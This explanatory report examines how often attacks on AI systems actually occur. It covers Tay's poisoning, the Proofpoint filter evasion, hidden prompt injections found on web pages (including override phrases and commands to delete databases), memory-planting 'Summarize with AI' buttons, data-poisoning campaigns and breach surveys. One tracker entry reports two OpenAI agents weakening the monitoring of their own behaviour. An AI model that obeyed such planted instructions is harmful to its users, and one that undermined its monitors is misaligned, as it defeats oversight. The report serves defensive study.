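Gartner included model theft in its 30%, so anyone scoring a similar forecast today would have to decide how to count these campaigns. Suppose someone adds the five campaigns in Anthropic's table to a register of 1,000 other attacks on AI systems. Model theft makes up 0.5% of the total if each developer's campaign counts as one attack, more than 99.999% if each exchange counts as one, and zero if the register excludes distillation as a commercial dispute.

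Counting exchanges would also make the total depend heavily on one company's investigations. Anthropic's published figures rose from 16 million in February to about 190 million in September. A register that included them would show attacks on AI growing roughly twelvefold in seven months, even if the number of every other kind of attack had stayed the same.

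## Which of these attacks have been seen outside the laboratory?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, often on models they had trained themselves. There is much less evidence about other attackers. In some cases, an attacker is known to have done harm. In others, we know only that someone tried, for example by publishing a web page with hidden instructions that assistants may never have followed. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on live products, which proves that the products were vulnerable but not that criminals exploited them.

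| Strongest evidence | Case | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by real attackers | Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | Data poisoning |
| Harm by real attackers | A tax authority's face recognition, reported in 2023 | Deceiving a classifier |
| Real attackers got past a model, harm unmeasured | Phishing pages, 2022 | Simple evasion |
| Attempts by real attackers | Hidden instructions on web pages, 2025–26 | Prompt injection |
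| Attempts by real companies | "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | Memory poisoning |
| Attempt by activists | Poison Fountain, 2026 | Data poisoning |
| Demonstration on a live product | Proofpoint's email filter, 2019 | Model theft and evasion |

If copying a model counts as an attack, the distillation campaigns in the previous section would belong with the first two rows of the table, because the resellers involved used stolen cards and API keys.

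### Tay and Proofpoint

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter in 2016. Its conversations directly influenced what it said later. According to PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the case record in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, users of the forum 4chan coordinated to send Tay abusive messages, and it began to write similar ones. Within 24 hours it was tweeting what Microsoft called "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images", according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*.

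Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a clear case of real attackers poisoning a deployed model, and they needed only a Twitter account to do it. Tay learned from strangers almost immediately, whereas providers of current language models train them in separate rounds and filter the data first. The same campaign would therefore take longer today and might not work. The nearest modern equivalents are assistants that save notes from what they read and safeguards that are retrained on users' jailbreaks.

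The attack on Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses, was a demonstration by two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers. Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed, where recipients could read them. According to the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS, the researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to find features that earned good scores. They then used those features to write malicious emails that got past the real filter.

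Pearce and Landers presented the work at the DerbyCon conference in 2019, and the flaw received an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Their method combined two of the three techniques in Gartner's forecast from the same year. The case also shows that a company can accidentally reveal its confidence scores, but it is not evidence that spammers used the method.

### How phishers got past a deployed detector

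In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for criminals who use the attack methods in research papers. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate a trusted company's site to steal passwords or money.

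The phishing detector described in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) compares a page's appearance with the genuine pages of brands such as PayPal. It blocks a page that closely resembles a brand's page but is not genuine, lets the page through if the resemblance is weak, and sends cases in between to a human analyst.

In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks that still worked. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

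The 9,000 pages can't be treated as a count of adversarial attacks, because a criminal whose page looks unusual may confuse a detector without knowing that it exists. The sample also leaves out the attackers who would have been most successful. If someone had computed a change that pushed a page's score low enough, the detector would have let the page through and no analyst would have reviewed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. Their evidence shows that simple tricks are common but doesn't establish whether more sophisticated ones are rare.

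Criminals probably have good reason to prefer simple methods. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so using fewer queries seems to have taken longer. Researchers usually count queries but not the attacker's working hours, which are an expense for a criminal.

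Real systems also give attackers less access and feedback than a typical experiment does. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. An attacker has to get past every layer, and the system does not respond immediately, so the attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

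A phishing page must fool a person as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past the stricter threshold of a deployed detector. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as fake. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. Evading the detector is therefore probably not the hardest part of the attack.

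More recent papers still cite this study. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against systems that detect network intrusions. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it adds no newer observations. Attacks on image services now need about 20 queries, so the sophisticated methods take less effort than they did when the phishing study appeared.

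### Prompt injections on public web pages

Prompt injections are easier to count, because an attacker who wants assistants to read a web page usually has to publish it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and added matches from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines. They checked all 31,206 matches, some of them in groups, and confirmed that 15,387 were injections. Most of the rest were harmless uses of the same phrases, for example in tutorials about prompt injection.

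The confirmed cases from Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent reading 1,000 random pages a day would come across one roughly every four months.

| What the instructions try to do | Instances | Websites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt the model's output, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
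| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some instances fall into more than one row. The 13 attempts at theft were on ten pages, which is at most one page in 120 million. The agent reading 1,000 random pages a day would need, on average, more than 300 years to find one. The first row also contains some dangerous instructions, including 157 for the model to run commands such as deleting a database.

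Khodayari and colleagues attribute about 80% of the instances of these planted instructions to the websites' own operators and 20% to people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements. Only 1.4% came from comments and similar contributions by users. Many operators seem to want to keep crawlers away or spoil the data they collect. About 87% of the instances were invisible to human visitors.

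The count depends heavily on a few sources. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the instances, and one website had 2,180. The search would also have missed disguised wording, most languages other than English, and pages that require a login. Agents also don't read pages at random, and an attacker can send an injection by email or put it on a page that a particular company's agent is likely to visit.

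The researchers then tested 100 different injections on 13 models. They gave each model the pages in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for commercial ones whose weights are private. Among the formats, the rate was highest for plain text, at 3.9%, because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that part of it was hidden.

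These rates may be too low. About half of the instances were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends along with a page, and only one of the four formats included them. In that format, the input was so long that 25.8% of runs ended in an error. But a run counted as a success if the model followed the instruction at all, even if it only printed random numbers, so a success does not show that anyone could have stolen data.

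Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, had Gemini classify the suspicious text, and had people check the results. It found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or deter crawlers. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and at least one was an experiment by the site's author.

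Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week.

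Khodayari and colleagues found that many injections last a long time. Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already had one in the saved copy. This overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because the sample leaves out injections removed before October 2025. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in the body of a page had disappeared, for example because a job listing had closed.

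The most determined attempt came from a scammer whose page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, described it in March 2026. The page contained 24 hidden injections, each meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. The scammer hid them in many ways, so that one could work if a filter caught the others. The page is good evidence of criminal intent, and Unit 42 called it the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass", but the group acknowledged that it knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system.

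### Buttons that plant a memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies add a second request, which tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The assistant receives both as if the user had typed them.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The links targeted several major assistants. Some prompts planted complete marketing copy, one promoted a site with an address easily mistaken for a well-known one, and one came from a security company. Microsoft found that every case involved a real business rather than hackers or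 scammers.

The researchers traced the trend to free, ready-made tools, including a software package that adds such buttons to a website. The makers promote these tools to marketers as a way to be cited more often by AI, much as others promoted earlier tools for ranking higher in search results. A company therefore needs no machine learning expertise to try this, and its marketing department may not see it as an attack.

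How well the attempts worked varied between assistants and changed over time as providers added protections. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its assistant, Copilot. Microsoft did not publish how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

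The 50 examples also don't show how common the practice is, because Microsoft counted different wordings, and any one of them could have gone out in a single email or in a million. Microsoft did not say how many links it reviewed. The sample would not include buttons on websites that nobody linked to by email. All the prompts contained words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but this may partly reflect the search, because Microsoft recommends looking for those words.

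Even so, the study is strong evidence that real companies try to manipulate assistants for profit. The searches of public web pages also found many attempts at promotion and very few at theft. Promotion carries little legal risk and can be profitable even if it works only occasionally, while stealing data requires an assistant that has access to something valuable and a way to send it out.

### Has anyone poisoned a leading model?

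Poison Fountain is an open attempt to damage commercial models through their training data. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project launched in early January 2026 and that its members ask website owners to hide links on their pages. The links lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. On their website, they say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they consider such systems a threat to humanity.

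There appears to be no public evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. When Landymore wrote, it was unclear how many site owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the code. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* still described the wider movement mainly by its goals.

The pretraining experiments suggest that the activists' goal is difficult. Buggy code has no trigger, so it competes with all the working code in the training data. The activists would need far more of it than the few hundred documents that can plant a simple backdoor. Providers can also test code automatically or exclude a source they recognise.

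A backdoor would be a more realistic goal, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker using training data to plant one in a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable commercial models). In the experiments described earlier, the researchers trained or fine-tuned the poisoned models themselves. Carlini and colleagues examined expired domains in ten image datasets and found no sign that anyone had used the domains for poisoning.

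The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears, and a provider that discovered one might have commercial reasons to fix it quietly. Tay's corruption, by contrast, became public within a day because anyone could read its tweets.

An outsider would also find it hard to prove that a suspected backdoor was real. Many jailbreaks make a model misbehave though nobody planted them, so finding a strange phrase that does this is not enough. An investigator would need to show that the phrase came from particular documents, that the provider trained on them, and that a model trained without them does not react to the phrase. Usually only the provider could do this.

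### What ATLAS and the incident databases hold

ATLAS illustrates its list of attack techniques with case studies. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one of them, counted 31 case studies in May 2025. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, gives a newer total of 57 case studies and 170 techniques.

EC-Council calls them "real-world case studies", but not all of them involve real attackers. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) described that year's additions as based on real attacks or "realistic red teaming exercises", in which testers act as attackers. Neither total shows how many cases are of each type. The individual records are more helpful; the one for Tay, for example, is labelled "incident". Fewer than 57 of the cases were real attacks, because researchers carried out some of them, such as Proofpoint.

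The cases also include attacks that don't target how models learn or respond. Trend Micro's contribution describes a route through cloud services and software containers to the computers that run AI, which is closer to an ordinary intrusion. Dark Reading mentions an early case of someone exploiting a misconfiguration at the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The intruder could have altered the company's data, but the article does not report that they did.

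The most expensive case was an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. MITRE (2023) put the losses at over $77 million and called the incident "an adversarial attack". That phrase can cover any way of deceiving a model, including a convincing fake video, so the attackers may not have computed tiny changes to an image. This could explain why Apruzzese and colleagues found no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, although MITRE's collection and that database may also contain different cases.

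The AI Incident Database is broader than ATLAS and includes harm that involved no attacker. In September 2024, MITRE launched a website where organisations can report AI incidents. These collections depend on someone noticing an attack and deciding to report it. ATLAS grew from 31 cases to 57 as contributors documented more attacks and exercises, but attackers may not have become more active at the same rate.

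When the forerunner of ATLAS came out in 2020, Charles Clancy of MITRE told Dark Reading that "AI isn’t the first avenue for our adversaries", particularly in attacks on critical infrastructure. Companies have since connected language models to email, customer records and payment systems, so attackers now have more to gain from attacking the models.

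## What do surveys and breach reports say about how common the attacks are?

Surveys cover attacks that organisations know of, including ones they never made public. In one survey, 13% of organisations reported a breach of their AI models or applications, while in another, 77% reported breaches related to AI. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and most of their headline figures combine adversarial inputs and data poisoning with ordinary intrusions into the systems around a model.

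### Early surveys and the 11%

In a 2020 Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see the risk as futuristic. Even if Microsoft had picked the 28 at random, the true share of organisations without the right tools could have been anywhere from about 73% to 96%. The survey result also measures readiness rather than attacks, since an organisation without the tools may never have been targeted.

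Gartner (2023) later asked about specific tools for reducing the risks of generative AI. Of the respondents, 26% were using or introducing privacy-enhancing technologies and 24% model-monitoring software. These figures don't show whether organisations had become better prepared since 2020, because an organisation can have one of these tools and still lack others it needs.

In another Gartner survey, 41% of organisations reported an AI security incident, according to VentureBeat. Of these incidents, 60% were data compromises by an internal party and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. The figures probably come from the survey announced in Gartner's *80% of Executives Think Automation Can Be Applied to Any Business Decision* (2022). According to FutureCIO's *80% of executives think AI can be applied to any business*, that survey's respondents were organisations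 that had deployed AI or planned to within three years.

If the 27% is a share of the organisations that had an incident, the share of all organisations with a malicious attack is

0.41 × 0.27 ≈ 0.11, or about 11%

But as VentureBeat words it, the 27% is a share of incidents, and one organisation can have many. Suppose 41 out of 100 organisations had 100 incidents between them, and 27 of these were malicious attacks. Those attacks could all have hit one organisation or each hit a different one, so anywhere from 1% to 27% of the 100 organisations could have been attacked.

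Even if 11% is right, it can't be read as a yearly rate, because VentureBeat gives no period for the incidents. It also isn't the share hit by adversarial inputs or poisoning, because "AI infrastructure" could include a server that someone entered with a stolen password.

Directly after a result from the security company HiddenLayer, the same article states that two in five organisations had an AI breach or incident, and that one in four of these were malicious. These figures are almost certainly Gartner's 41% and 27%, rounded, but readers could easily mistake them for the results of a second survey that agrees with Gartner's.

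The article also credits an unnamed 2023 Gartner report with finding that nearly 30% of organisations using AI had experienced data poisoning. This is hard to believe, because poisoning alone would have hit almost three times as many organisations as the 11% that had any malicious attack on their AI infrastructure. The article elsewhere repeats Gartner's 30% forecast from 2019, so the poisoning figure may be a garbled version of that forecast.

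### Gartner's 2025 survey

Between March and May 2025, Gartner asked 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region about attacks in the previous 12 months. Of these leaders, 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt, 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications, and 62% reported a deepfake attack.

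The 32% figure is useful because it covers only one kind of adversarial input. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the survey doesn't establish that attacks through prompts are more common than attacks on infrastructure. The two figures can't be added because some organisations probably had both kinds of attack, so the share with at least one is between 32% and 61%.

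Most of the deepfake attacks probably targeted people. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* reports that 44% of respondents had encountered deepfakes in audio calls with a supposed employee and 36% in video calls. A deepfake can also target a model, such as one that checks customers' faces. Gartner's 62% includes deepfakes that exploited "automated processes", but the announcement doesn't give their share.

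Gartner's announcement doesn't define an attack either. If a shopper tells a store's chatbot to ignore its system prompt and the chatbot refuses, one security leader might report an attack, while another might ignore the attempt or never hear of it. A public chatbot will probably get a few such attempts a year, so the 32% may largely reflect which companies had a chatbot and read its logs.

### IBM's breached organisations

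IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, researched by the Ponemon Institute, covers only organisations that have had a data breach. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of them had a breach targeting AI models or applications.

This is a fifth of the organisations that had a data breach, not a fifth of all organisations. If one organisation in ten had a breach during the year, and a fifth of those had one targeting AI, then 2% of all organisations would have had a breach targeting AI.

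The previous year's figure was 13%, from the first edition of the study to cover AI security (IBM, 2025). The true increase may be smaller than the reported one, because Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that another 8% in 2025 did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI. If all of them had had a breach, the 2025 figure would have been 21%, about the same as in 2026. Some of the increase may also be because organisations had more AI for attackers to target in the second year.

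The most common causes in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of the breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. It adds that 92% of the organisations with such a breach lacked proper access controls for their AI. These findings fit Smith and Ingram's view that conventional intrusions are often more practical.

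Causes and techniques can overlap, however. An attacker might use a compromised plug-in to deliver a prompt injection, and the breach would then count under plug-ins. IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $5.89 million when it involved prompt injection and $6.07 million when it involved model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. IBM's published summaries of the 2026 edition don't report how often either technique occurred, and they don't mention poisoning. The averages for the two techniques may rest on few cases, since only about 120 organisations had any breach targeting AI.

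The 2025 edition also covered evasion attacks. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* describes them as rare but potentially very damaging, and says that four out of five organisations were assessing the risk.

IBM's press release instead leads with the finding that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled". These attacks used AI as a tool, mostly to make deepfakes and malware. This quarter of malicious breaches is easy to confuse with the fifth of organisations whose own AI was the target.

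### Reports on cyberattacks in general

Three large reports from 2026 cover cyberattacks of every kind, but their published findings include much more about attackers' use of AI than about attacks on AI.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the company's annual study of data breaches. Intruders got in through a software flaw in 31% of the breaches. Its findings on AI are that attackers use it to exploit known flaws faster, that the share of employees who often use AI tools rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and that AI crawler traffic is growing quickly. It gives no figure for attacks on models.

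Verizon's report also has a section on AI, based on research with Anthropic. The research examined 793 attackers, and the median attacker used AI for 15 different techniques, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026). Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that they sorted the attackers' activities using ATT&CK, the catalogue of ordinary intrusions. Such an analysis can show how criminals use a model to break into a company, but it isn't designed to count prompt injections or poisoned datasets, which belong in ATLAS.

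The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts incidents, so its report is the closest of the three to a record that could test Gartner's forecast. ENISA (2026) found that 51.3% of the activity it recorded in 2025 was attempts to overwhelm a website or service with traffic, and 39.5% was unauthorised access. The report has chapters on cybercrime, state-backed groups, information manipulation, hacktivists and software vulnerabilities, but none on attacks against AI systems. Its summary mentions that attackers increasingly use AI.

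ENISA's figures also show how unstable an attack type's share of incidents can be. In the previous edition, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, traffic floods made up 77% of nearly 4,900 incidents, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe*. The periods covered by the two editions overlap by six months. Activists launch many of these floods in response to political events, and each wave changes the share of every other kind of attack.

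The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has the best sample. The research company Ipsos interviewed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It weighted the answers to represent all UK businesses that have more than one person and use computers. In the previous 12 months, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, and 38% had received phishing.

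The survey lists ten types of attack, none of which is an attack on an AI model. A business could have reported one as "other", a category that 2% of all businesses and 7% of large ones chose. If every "other" attack had targeted a model, 2% of businesses would have reported one. The figure could be up to about 6% among the 31% of businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it. These limits are rough, because a business might have reported an attack on its chatbot under another heading, such as unauthorised access.

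Salivio (2026), in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness*, reported that security specialists had noticed this gap in coverage and questioned whether the government's approach matched the scale of AI-driven threats. The survey did cover defences, and found that 24% of businesses that used AI or were considering it had practices for managing its security risks.

### Why the figures disagree

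Companies that sell security products publish some of the highest figures. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, found that 77% of companies had identified AI-related breaches, according to VentureBeat. CIO Influence describes a survey of 250 IT leaders, probably a later edition of the same study, in which 74% definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024. Tenable, another security company, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that a third of organisations that run AI had had an AI-related breach, according to TechNadu's *AI Progress Hits Pause*.

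| Source | Who or what the percentage describes | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| HiddenLayer | Companies | An AI-related breach | 77% |
| CIO Influence | Organisations of 250 IT leaders | A definite AI breach in 2024 | 74% |
| Tenable and Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations that run AI | An AI-related data breach | about 33% |
| Gartner, 2025 | Organisations of 302 security leaders | An attack through an AI application's prompt | 32% |
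| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had a data breach | A breach targeting AI models or applications | over 20% |
| DSIT | UK businesses | Any attack outside the ten listed types | 2% |

Wording probably explains much of the difference. An "AI-related breach" could include an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot, which involves no attacker. Such leaks are common. *68% of Organizations Experienced Data Leakage From Employee AI Usage* (Sutherland, 2025) reports a survey by the data-security company Metomic that counted only these leaks. People also tend to report more incidents of a given type when the questionnaire names it. Gartner asked specifically about attacks through prompts, while British businesses would have had to think of them themselves.

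The choice of respondents matters too. Over half of the British businesses interviewed had fewer than ten employees, and many of them used no AI at all. Security leaders who answer an industry survey are more likely to work for large companies with many AI applications, and each application is another chance for something to go wrong. Gartner (2026) estimated that 3% of companies' generative AI applications had a major security incident in 2025. If incidents are independent, a company with ten applications has a

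1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

chance of at least one major incident. With 100 applications, the chance is 95%. A rate of 3% and a rate of 95% could therefore describe the same year, the first counting applications and the second counting large companies.

A sponsor's interest may explain some of the rest. A company that sells protection for AI benefits from a high number, and it chooses the questions, the respondents and the headline result. Gartner and IBM also sell advice or security products, though their figures are lower. Readers cannot easily separate a sponsor's influence from the effect of a vague question unless the sponsor publishes the full questionnaire, as DSIT (2026) does in a technical annex.

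Such details can affect whether breaches appear to be rising or falling. The survey covered by CIO Influence presents its 74% as an increase from 67% the year before, but if HiddenLayer's earlier 77% describes that same year, the share fell. The two earlier figures may differ because the 67% includes only companies that were certain of a breach and the 77% also includes those that suspected one.

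### What this kind of study can measure

Surveys can measure what organisations believe and how well they have prepared, and can also reveal incidents that organisations hide from the public. In the survey of 250 IT leaders, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared for their reputation.

Repeating a survey can show change if the question and the sampling stay the same. DSIT changed its main question about attacks in 2023/2024 and warns readers not to compare the results with earlier years. Since then, the share of businesses that identified an attack fell from 50% to 43% and has stayed there. No survey of attacks on AI has published even three years of results using the same wording.

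Most of these surveys ask whether an organisation had an attack, so they can't show how many attacks took place. DSIT also asked about the number of cyber crimes, a narrower category than attacks. About 19% of businesses were victims in the previous year. The typical victim experienced three crimes, but the average was 19 because some businesses experienced far more. In total, there were about 5.19 million crimes against roughly 267,000 businesses. The published results of the AI surveys don't include such counts.

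Gartner's forecast was about the share of attacks that used a particular technique, which nobody can calculate without counts of attacks. In Gartner's 2025 survey, about 97 organisations reported at least one attack through a prompt and 88 reported at least one on their infrastructure. If each had exactly one attack of each kind it reported, prompts would account for 52% of the two kinds combined. If each of the 97 had 1,000 attacks through prompts instead, the survey results would be the same but the share would be 99.9%.

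Most organisations in these surveys are customers of AI services, so they also have trouble detecting some techniques. The shop, for example, could report hostile messages to its assistant, but it couldn't tell whether someone had poisoned the underlying model. Only the provider could determine that, or notice a competitor copying the model through thousands of accounts. A survey of hundreds of companies may include very few providers.

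Security companies that screen their customers' prompts can estimate what share of prompts are attacks, which surveys of organisations cannot do. Check Point Research (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious texts, which are typical of indirect prompt injection, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed in May. This rate depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, about half of that 1% would be false alarms. The prompts that one company observes may also differ from those sent to AI services in general.

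## Why can nobody say how large the threat is?

In 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, produced two very different totals. Its latest list of the ten greatest risks to language-model applications draws on 7,714 security incidents, according to Cyber Security News, while its round-up of exploits from 1 January to 11 April covers eight, according to Claw Times.

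The totals are consistent because they count different things. The eight are major incidents from about three months, while the 7,714 include entries from public vulnerability databases. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, so these databases can grow even if no attacks occur. Even the eight include a case in which attackers used Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies, so the model wasn't the target.

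### Reports, incidents and attacks

Suppose someone sends the shop's assistant 128 versions of a prompt injection, and one of them exposes the order histories of 2,000 customers. The shop could report 128 queries, one campaign, or one successful attack, and it could count either itself as the one victim or the 2,000 customers as victims, because no standard specifies which number to report.

Public databases have the same problem. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). That is about four reports per incident, so a count of reports partly measures how much press coverage incidents received.

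The totals also depend on how each database finds its entries. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* compares two trackers in 2025. The AI Incident Database had collected 1,140 incidents since it began, while a mostly automated monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was adding about 330 reports a month. Depending on the database, incidents can appear to be falling or rising. In the AI Vulnerability Database, which relies on contributors, Krawczyk and colleagues found five reports from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. In a catalogue by the research firm AIMultiple, 2025 accounts for 104 incidents, more than half the total.

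### Categories that mix tool and target

In July 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026), a story about attackers using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. The monitor gave it the label "Robustness & digital security", which it also gives to attempts to plant memories in AI assistants, so a search by label returns both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. The AI Incident Database has a single category for security vulnerabilities and attacks, which can group a flaw that nobody has exploited with a theft.

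Some trackers include events that involve no adversarial input or poisoned data, and some that involve no attacker. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, from a company that sells AI security, has two entries dated 21 October 2026. One is an ordinary software supply-chain intrusion, in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, a software package for connecting programs to language models. The other is a case of model misbehaviour with no attacker, in which two of OpenAI's own agents weakened the monitoring of their behaviour.

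The same ambiguity affects the largest number in recent news. *Scoop*, an Axios article by Madison Mills (2026), reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of "security incidents", meaning problematic actions by the models themselves. A reader who took the phrase to mean attacks on the models would greatly overestimate the threat.

Knowing how many incidents were intentional doesn't tell us how many were attacks on AI systems. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries in the AI Incident Database, 51% of reported incidents were intentional. But the most common type of system involved was deepfake video generators, whose users usually want to deceive other people rather than a model.

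### How a share of 30% can look like 6%

Suppose there are 1,000 AI-related attacks in a year, of which 300 target models and 700 use AI as a tool. Attacks on models then make up 30% of the total. A company that loses money to a deepfake phone call will probably find out, while one whose assistant read a poisoned document may not. If victims detect 10% of the attacks on models and 70% of the others, the record contains 30 of the first kind and 490 of the second:

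30 / (30 + 490) ≈ 5.8%

More generally, if *d*₁ is the detection rate for attacks on models and *d*₂ is the rate for attacks that use AI as a tool, then

recorded odds = true odds × (*d*₁ / *d*₂)

Here the true odds are 300 to 700, or 0.43, and the recorded odds are a seventh of that. Detection rates of 1% and 7% would distort the share just as much. An analyst needs the ratio of the two detection rates to recover the true share, and nobody appears to have measured it.

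Better detection would also make attacks on models seem more common even if their actual number hadn't changed. If victims began to notice 20% of these attacks instead of 10%, the number recorded would double from 30 to 60, and their share of the record would rise to 10.9%.

The definition of an attack on a model matters even more. Suppose the original 300 include only poisoning, model theft and altered images or files, and 500 prompt injections went uncounted. Including them raises the true share from 300 out of 1,000 to 800 out of 1,500.

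| What counts as an attack on a model | True share | Recorded share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The original 300 | 30% | 5.8% |
| The original 300 and 500 prompt injections | 53% | 14% |

The last figure assumes that victims also detect 10% of the prompt injections. All the numbers are invented, but analysts do have to choose between rows like these. R Street Institute's *Safeguarding AI*, a guide for policymakers, counts prompt injection as a form of adversarial machine learning. In its forecast, Gartner listed data poisoning, model theft and adversarial samples without saying whether prompt injection counts as one of them. Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether the forecast was far too high or far too low.

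### Attacks that look like mistakes

R Street Institute describes prompt injection as making a chatbot hallucinate or give biased answers. Language models also do both without an attacker. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a kettle's one-year guarantee lasts five years. The model may have invented this, the returns policy may have been out of date, or someone may have edited a page that the chatbot read. To find out which, the shop would need the exact text that went into the model, which it may not have kept.

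Classifiers have a similar problem. Smith and Ingram point out that a model's accuracy tends to fall over time as the world becomes less like its training data, and that an attacker can exploit this drift with inputs suited to the new conditions. If the forum's classifier began to let more violent pictures through, its owner would probably retrain it without asking whether an attacker had caused the decline.

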